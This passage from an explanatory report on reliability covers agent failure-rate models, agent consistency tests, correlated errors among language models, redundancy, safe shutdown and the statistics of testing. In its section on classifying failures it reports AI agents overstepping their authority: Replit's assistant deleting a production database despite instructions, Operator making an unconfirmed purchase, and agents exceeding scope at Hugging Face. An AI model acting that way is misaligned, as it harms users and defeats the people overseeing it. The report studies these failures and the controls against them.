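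Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, which changes the curve's shape. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The agent will complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, and nearly all the two-hour tasks it completes will be easy ones. If every task had the same failure rate, it would complete only 20% of two-hour tasks (0.45 squared). The 50% horizon for the mixture is about 45 minutes and the 80% horizon about 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. That is close to METR's ratios, even though the failure rate never changes during any task.

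### Later tests of Ord's model

Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull formula, which engineers use for ageing parts, to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, generally between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Read literally, a value below 1 means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first half hour is less likely to fail in the next.

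Ord accepted this in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". But Hamilton had found that the Weibull formula fitted about as well as METR's curve: each fitted better for seven models. The table compares the three formulas for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
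|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

The last two formulas agree on the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. A company that needs an agent to be right 99% of the time would therefore set very different limits on task length depending on which formula it used, and METR's data aren't enough to determine which is correct. Hamilton estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

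A shape parameter β below 1 does not show that agents get more reliable as they work. Hard tasks in a benchmark can produce the same pattern, as early defects do in a fleet of robots. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when β is below 1, a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task can produce exactly the same curve.

Zhao therefore used repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult one-hour task succeeds. If the failure rate rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed, because neither short run reaches the riskier second half hour.

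In METR's public records of tens of thousands of runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. The results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in the older set of records and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer set. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, the results no longer suggested a rising rate for any of those ten. The analysis also relies on the assumption that long tasks are equivalent to short ones continued for longer. If long tasks are also harder per minute, they would produce the same pattern. Settling this would require testing versions of the same task at several lengths.

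Ord's formula is still a useful rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but it doesn't justify promising 99% success. The horizon is also shorter than METR's headline figure when an agent must succeed every time. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter.

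### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested how consistently agents perform. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, work with files and reason in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

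Each agent attempted every task five times with the same wording. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, but the results still varied. One reason is that a busy server may group requests differently, which changes how it rounds numbers.

For each task they calculated the share of successful runs, p, and a consistency score:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. Three successes give 0.04. Five successes or five failures give 1, because the result never varies. The agent's overall consistency is its average score across all tasks. Using only five runs inflates the score somewhat. If coin tosses decided every result, the average would be 0.2 with five runs but would approach zero with many.

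The researchers then had another model reword each task in five ways, some with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. They changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and made software tools fail with timeouts, server errors and incomplete replies. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result and used a language model to check its actions for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

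Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings into a reliability score. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. This may be because the airline service tasks in τ-bench allow only a limited set of actions, while an agent searching the web for GAIA can go wrong in many more ways.

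Even the newest models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computing an agent used for the same task also varied widely, which makes costs hard to predict.

Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but the tool test may have been easier than it sounds. The researchers introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but their published code retries each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls would then return an error to the agent. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can send an agent on a different search.

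The newer models were better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their average success rate. But on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail, and some of the latest were worse, so their confidence ratings are little help to a user who wants to check only the doubtful answers. Safety violations, most often wrong charges and refunds, became less frequent, and serious ones were rare. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

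The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one agent program, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different program might change the results. The language model that judged violations can make mistakes. Agents in actual use may be less consistent than the ones tested, because developers often allow some randomness to improve accuracy.

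### Will more capable agents become reliable anyway?

Equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail, so Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They say the separate measurement becomes unnecessary only as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and that agents are still far from that accuracy on realistic tasks.

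Some evidence supports the objection, though. The published version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The consistency score can also fall when an agent improves. A model that never solves a task scores 1, and a successor that solves it in three of five runs scores 0.04, although most users would prefer the successor. A flat score can therefore hide real progress. The share of tasks an agent solves in all five runs would be easier to interpret.

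Still, the objection does not explain why larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, or why the newest models were no better at identifying their failures on GAIA. Greater capability does seem to have led to fewer violations and better average confidence. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its findings may not apply to models released since then.

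### Classifying what went wrong

Reports of incidents outside the laboratory show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents complete. Pan and colleagues therefore use these reports to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates. Each of the four levels in their classification needs a different remedy, and a severe incident can involve several levels.

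Pan and colleagues class the invented references in Deloitte's report and a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot as component-level failures, meaning failures in the model or its supporting data and software. The chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages. Checking sources before an answer goes out can catch such mistakes.

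An agent's operating loop, its cycle of acting and checking, can fail even when each output looks plausible. For example, the agent may rely on outdated notes, skip a check, keep retrying a failed action or ask for help too late. Bing Chat's decline over long conversations is an example of this kind of failure, although its false claims were also component failures. Developers can address operating loop failures by limiting retries and giving the agent a way to return to an earlier state.

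Conduct failures occur when an agent does something it has no authority to do. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents exceeded their authorised scope during an evaluation and affected systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

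In the Replit case, the delete command itself may have worked as designed. The assistant had permission to delete the database, and the people who set it up relied on a written instruction to prevent that. Such an instruction is just part of a language model's input, and the model may or may not follow it. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and sending each significant action through a separate program that the agent can't change. That program could have refused to delete the database whatever the model produced.

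Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed these weaknesses before release. For Replit's assistant, they suggest rewording the tasks to see whether it still obeyed the ban on deletion. The test seems sensible, but they proposed it in hindsight and did not run it on the product.

The fourth level covers networks of agents and the rules for managing them. Suppose a manager tells one agent to tidy up a database but keep all customer records. That agent passes a summary to a second, which passes a shorter one to a third, and the instruction to keep customer records gets lost. The third agent deletes the records while following its instructions exactly. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. They recommend checking every important action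 against the original authorisation instead of the latest summary.

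## Can backups and safe shutdown contain a failure?

The separate checking program that Pan and colleagues recommend for AI agents is a kind of backup. If an agent issues a command to delete a database, the database survives unless the checking program also fails. How much a backup helps therefore depends on how often it fails at the same time as the system it backs up.

### The parallel rule

A robot's shoulder has two brakes, and either can hold the arm. If each brake fails on one use in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

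0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. With the 30 actuators, one failure was enough to stop the robot, so every extra part made it less reliable. Here every extra part makes the system more reliable.

But oil from one leaking seal may reach both brakes, or a technician may misadjust both on the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple model assumes that a share c of each brake's failures comes from causes that disable all the brakes at once, and that the rest are independent. If each brake fails with probability p, the chance that all n brakes fail is approximately

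c × p + ((1 − c) × p)^n

If 10% of each brake's failures come from a cause that disables both brakes, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is roughly eleven times the probability if the brakes failed independently.

| Number of brakes | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 10% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
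| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

A third brake would add almost nothing here. Halving the share of brake failures that have a common cause, to 5%, would help far more, because two brakes would then fail together only once in about 1,700 uses. So engineers try to make backups different from each other. They run cables along separate routes, use separate power supplies, buy from two manufacturers or measure the same thing in two ways. For example, a camera pointed at the robot's elbow is a better check on a worn encoder than a second encoder of the same age.

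Copies of a program have the same systematic faults, which is why Ariane 5's backup unit failed along with the active one. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they make different mistakes, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the benefit of spare hardware, whose parts wear out independently, does not automatically carry over to software.

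### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

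Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed in 0.07% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

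Some programmers made the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a line, they tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Roughly half of all the faults involved more than one program. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults appeared at both universities. Programmers probably made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

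The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the student programmers' methods casual and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

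Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. The Los Angeles study had published no failure rates. One of the critics later took part in a NASA experiment with 20 programs, and its results also contradicted the assumption of independent failures.

Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of whether programs fail independently, but their data also show that voting helps. Groups of three programs failed in 0.004% of cases, while single programs failed in 0.07%, about 18 times as often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' failure rate would have been about 0.0001%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming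 independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, when 115 such cases were expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification asked for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents calculated the circle passing through all three, which is too big when the points form a long, flat triangle.

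Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. This matches the brake calculation, since voting can overrule a mistake that only one program makes but not one that two of the three share.

### Shared errors among language models

Developers often ask several language models the same question and take the majority answer, or use one model to check another. Both methods work best if the models make different mistakes.

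*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Part of that agreement may come from the questions, since two unrelated models will both choose a wrong option if it is especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each option was. They found that tempting options did not explain all of the agreement. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the remaining excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing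 had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two replies was better, using examples with known answers. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges made from five small open models, ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth only 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. On 400 examples, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their average of 92%.

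Strong and weak models shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models alone. Adding models that make different errors doesn't help much if they are often wrong.

Other recent results point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
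- In *ClinEdge (2026)*, pairs drawn from seven AI systems passed or failed the same patient cases 74.4% of the time, against 66.8% expected from independent failures. There were only 32 cases.
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong (2026)*, the correlation between models from six companies fell from 0.43 to 0.21 when the researchers changed how they graded 41 answers.

The last result is a warning against relying on any one of these numbers, though the correlation stayed positive under both gradings.

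Asking the same model again is a weaker check. *MortarBench (2026)* gave models two versions of each mortgage question, with different documents. A model that got the first version wrong was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as one that got the first right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 GPT-4.1 answers to each of a set of difficult science questions. Even when at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

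### The Boeing 737 MAX

A backup also doesn't help if the system never uses it. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, one on each side of the nose. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it used only one sensor on each flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, resuming each time after the pilots corrected it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading from one sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

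The other sensor was working in both aircraft. Comparing the two would have shown that one was wrong, though not which one. That would have been enough reason to turn MCAS off, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

With this protection, a fault in either sensor turns MCAS off, so MCAS will be unavailable about twice as often as with one sensor. That trade-off makes sense for a function the aircraft can do without, but not for one it needs to stay in the air.

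The same trade-off explains one of Knight and Leveson's arguments with their critics. A critic claimed that three programs with three different wrong answers had not failed as a system, because the voter would detect the disagreement and give no answer. Knight and Leveson objected that a program that never gave an answer would then count as perfectly reliable. Whether giving no answer is acceptable depends on the job. An aircraft needs its flight controls continuously, but a train can wait at a red light. Swedish State Railways ran two different programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed.

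### How machines detect a failure and respond

A watchdog timer is a separate counter that runs down unless the main program keeps resetting it. A robot's program might have to reset it every 20 milliseconds. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero, and a circuit restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. A watchdog detects a program that has stopped, but not one that keeps running and sends wrong commands.

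Engineers can guard against wrong commands with a simple backup controller. A complicated program, perhaps a trained model, drives the robot while a much simpler backup program checks its speed and distance from obstacles. The backup takes over only if the robot is about to become unable to stop safely. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 centimetres to stop. If the takeover takes a tenth of a second, the robot travels another 20 centimetres, so the backup has to act when an obstacle is still 70 centimetres away. Engineers can verify the backup program thoroughly without having to prove anything about the complicated one. But both programs may depend on the same camera, and if the camera misses an obstacle, neither will brake.

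Some machines can continue in a reduced-function mode. A delivery robot that loses one of its two cameras might return home at walking pace. A slower robot needs less distance to stop, so it can manage with poorer information. Designers have to limit how long such a mode may last, or owners will keep using a damaged robot as if it were only slow.

An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine. Under IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, it must either cut the power at once or brake the machine under control and then cut the power. The stop circuit should not depend on the program it is meant to stop. If the button is on a wireless remote, the remote should send a continuous "keep running" signal, so that losing the connection also stops the robot.

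AI agents have similar controls. Pan and colleagues list kill switches, which stop an agent, and circuit breakers, which can cut off part of a network before a failure spreads. Here too, stopping can cause harm. If an agent is stopped after paying half of a company's suppliers, someone has to work out which suppliers have been paid.

### Where is it safe to stop?

After a fault, a fixed robot arm can usually enter a good safe state, a condition in which it poses acceptably little danger. Springs clamp its brakes shut when the power goes off, so the arm stays where it is. But if the arm has pinned someone against a table, the brakes hold it there, and rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

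Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall. A robot whose weight is centred 90 centimetres above its ankles falls much like an upside-down pendulum, with its lean doubling about every fifth of a second. To shut down safely, the robot has to stay in control long enough to crouch or sit down, which requires working motors, sensors and software. Some faults disable all three, so people may have to stay farther away than the robot's arms can reach.

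An aircraft cannot shut down completely until it lands, so its essential controls need backups that can take over. Less important functions can switch off. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew landed using backup procedures.

The usual safe state for a car is standing still. But a stationary car is a hazard in a fast lane or on a railway crossing, so self-driving cars may try to pull over before stopping.

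On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 11 kilometres an hour and injuring her further. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it moved the car out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was.

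Pulling over would have been sensible after a scrape with another car. But the right safe state depended on what the robotaxi had hit, and its software had got that wrong. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision. Staying put whenever the situation is unclear will sometimes block traffic, but that is usually much less harmful than driving over someone.

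In August 2026 a humanoid robot fell on its back at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV (2026) reports that its remote-control connection had "reportedly failed" and that engineers appeared to struggle to power it down. The Italian news agency Adnkronos also reports that its legs kept moving after the remote stopped working. Neither report cites an investigation or an explanation from the manufacturer, so the cause is unconfirmed. The remote may have failed, but the robot's balance program could also have kept trying to walk or get up after the fall.

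If the connection did fail, the robot should have noticed the missing signal and stopped. The engineers' apparent difficulty in stopping it is worrying whatever the cause, because an emergency stop should work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. The main objection to cutting a robot's power also no longer applies once it is on the floor.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of care can prevent every accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to interrupt the sequence. Perrow expected that in a system with both properties, small failures would sooner or later combine in a way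 nobody had foreseen and spread before anyone understood them.

His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, misjudged the amount of water around the reactor and reduced the emergency cooling. Perrow also warned that backups add parts and connections, which create new ways for a system to fail. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

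Nancy Leveson, who had carried out the 27-program experiment with Knight, proposed instead in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents happen when a system does not adequately enforce the constraints that keep it safe. One such constraint is that the arm must not move while anyone is inside the fence. Hardware, software, managers and regulators can all help enforce it. The earlier example of a robot that restarts beside a kneeling technician fits this explanation well, since every part worked and the program followed its specification.

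Perrow and Leveson agree that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system, but they disagree about whether designers must foresee each dangerous combination of events. Leveson thinks designers can often avoid having to do this by enforcing safety constraints, whatever sequence of events threatens them, and by choosing a simpler or less tightly coupled design. Perrow doubted that organisations could keep such control for long in the most complex systems.

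Air travel is the best evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Perrow, who classed aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, although aircraft did not become simpler in those years. Perrow could answer that he predicted only that such accidents would happen, not how often, but a claim consistent with any accident rate gives engineers little guidance.

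Perrow's warning about backups has better support. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented close calls in the US nuclear forces, including some that began with warning or safety equipment. He had expected the record to support Perrow's critics but concluded that it fitted Perrow's theory better.

One weakness of Leveson's account is that an investigator can always name a missing constraint after an accident. "Do not move until you know where the pedestrian is" seems obvious now, but Cruise's engineers had not built it into the car. It is fairer to test whether her method finds such constraints before an accident. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas report comparisons in which it found every accident scenario that older methods found, and more. In some of them, a real accident had happened that the analysts had not been told about,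 and only her method found its cause. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's developers.

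## Can testing show that a machine is reliable enough?

Engineers start looking for possible failures before they have a machine to test. Leveson and Thomas compared their method with older ones, including failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. FMEA works forward from a faulty part to the harm it could do, while fault tree analysis works backward from the harm to its causes.

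### Predicting failures on paper

In an FMEA, a team goes through a machine part by part and writes down how each part could fail, what would happen and how anyone would notice. The team often scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The table covers four parts of a hypothetical warehouse robot that carries loaded shelves past people.

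| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Hard to detect | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner: dusty window | Robot misses a person | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Vision model: confuses two cartons | Customer gets the wrong item | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |
| Brakes: worn pads | Robot stops too late | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Battery: sudden voltage drop | Robot blocks an aisle | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

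Multiplying the ratings ranks the carton mix-ups above the worn brakes, although only the brakes can injure anyone. The *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019), which many carmakers use, therefore replaced multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight.

Pan and colleagues extend FMEA to AI systems. Their version includes failures such as an agent reusing outdated notes, or an answer changing when a user rewords the question. They list warning signs and controls for each failure. One warning sign of distribution shift is a rise in errors on a fixed set of test cases.

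A fault tree starts with the event the engineers want to prevent. Suppose a person steps in front of the warehouse robot. The robot hits the person if it fails to detect them or if its brakes fail. It fails to detect them only if the scanner and the camera both miss them. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000, the camera one in 100, and the brakes fail once in 100,000 stops, the chance of a collision is about

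0.001 × 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. This assumes that the scanner and the camera fail independently. If dust blinds both of them in one encounter in 5,000, the tree needs another branch, and the chance of a collision rises to about one in 4,500. An engineer who never thought of dust would calculate a risk eleven times too low, and nothing in the arithmetic would reveal the mistake.

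Both methods cover only failures that somebody has thought of. Ariane 5's designers had planned for the failure of one navigation unit, but not for a flight path that would shut down both units. Testing can expose failures that nobody predicted if it runs long enough to trigger them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes n tasks without a failure. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Engineers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

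(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

If a robot completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day could therefore pass this test and still fail three times a day on average. The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.3% would pass only one such test in 20, not that the tested robot has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. To support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 tasks, the robot must complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

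The test tasks also have to resemble the robot's actual work. A thousand attempts to lift the same box from the same place provide little evidence that the robot can lift other boxes.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a machine that runs continuously, reliability is measured per hour instead of per task. To show with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

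In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even when testing 10,000 copies at once, engineers should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

They also examined whether engineers could repair faults as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

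Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system gets one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 1.3 years. This doesn't help with an aircraft's flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argued that nobody could demonstrate such high reliability in complex software before use. Combining test results with other evidence, including backups and good engineering practice, allowed stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

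### Can design evidence fill the gap?

The usual reply is that engineers know much more about a program than its test results show. They may have kept it simple, reviewed every line or proved parts of it correct. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) treats such work as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, and calls the chance of this the program's "probability of perfection".

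A small calculation shows how much this can add. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a program has a fault, and that such a fault would cause a failure in one case out of 1,000. If the program then handles 3,000 cases without failing, the chance that it has the fault drops to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055

and the chance that it fails on the next case is about one in 180,000. The rule of three, which ignores the reviewers' opinion, gives only an upper bound of one in 1,000 from the same test. But if the fault causes a failure only once in ten million cases, 3,000 cases will almost never expose it, and the chance of a fault stays at 10%.

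The result then depends on whether the 10% is right. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the evidence needed to justify this kind of figure, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses that predict extremely rare accidents are often wrong. If one analysis in 1,000 overlooks a fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours, such faults alone produce an average of one failure per ten million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate of one per billion hours.

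How much reliability engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and Littlewood and Strigini objected when colleagues credited them with setting a fixed limit. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The reply therefore succeeds for some simple systems that engineers can analyse thoroughly, but it is much weaker for a trained vision model, which has no complete specification to check it against.

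### How many miles without a death?

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to match human drivers. They used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

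Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data from nearly 100 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into use.

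By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it does not settle whether the cars are reliable enough. The distance is sufficient only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately from serious injuries.

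### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide stronger evidence. Waymo reported the reductions in this table. The counts are calculated from its published figures, and the 95% intervals from the counts, assuming the human crash rate is exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
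| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance, but not for an unfair comparison. Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles. The company publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check the calculations.

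The human crash rate comes from police reports and mileage records in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for serious injury or airbag crashes in this way.

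A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the lower human figure would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

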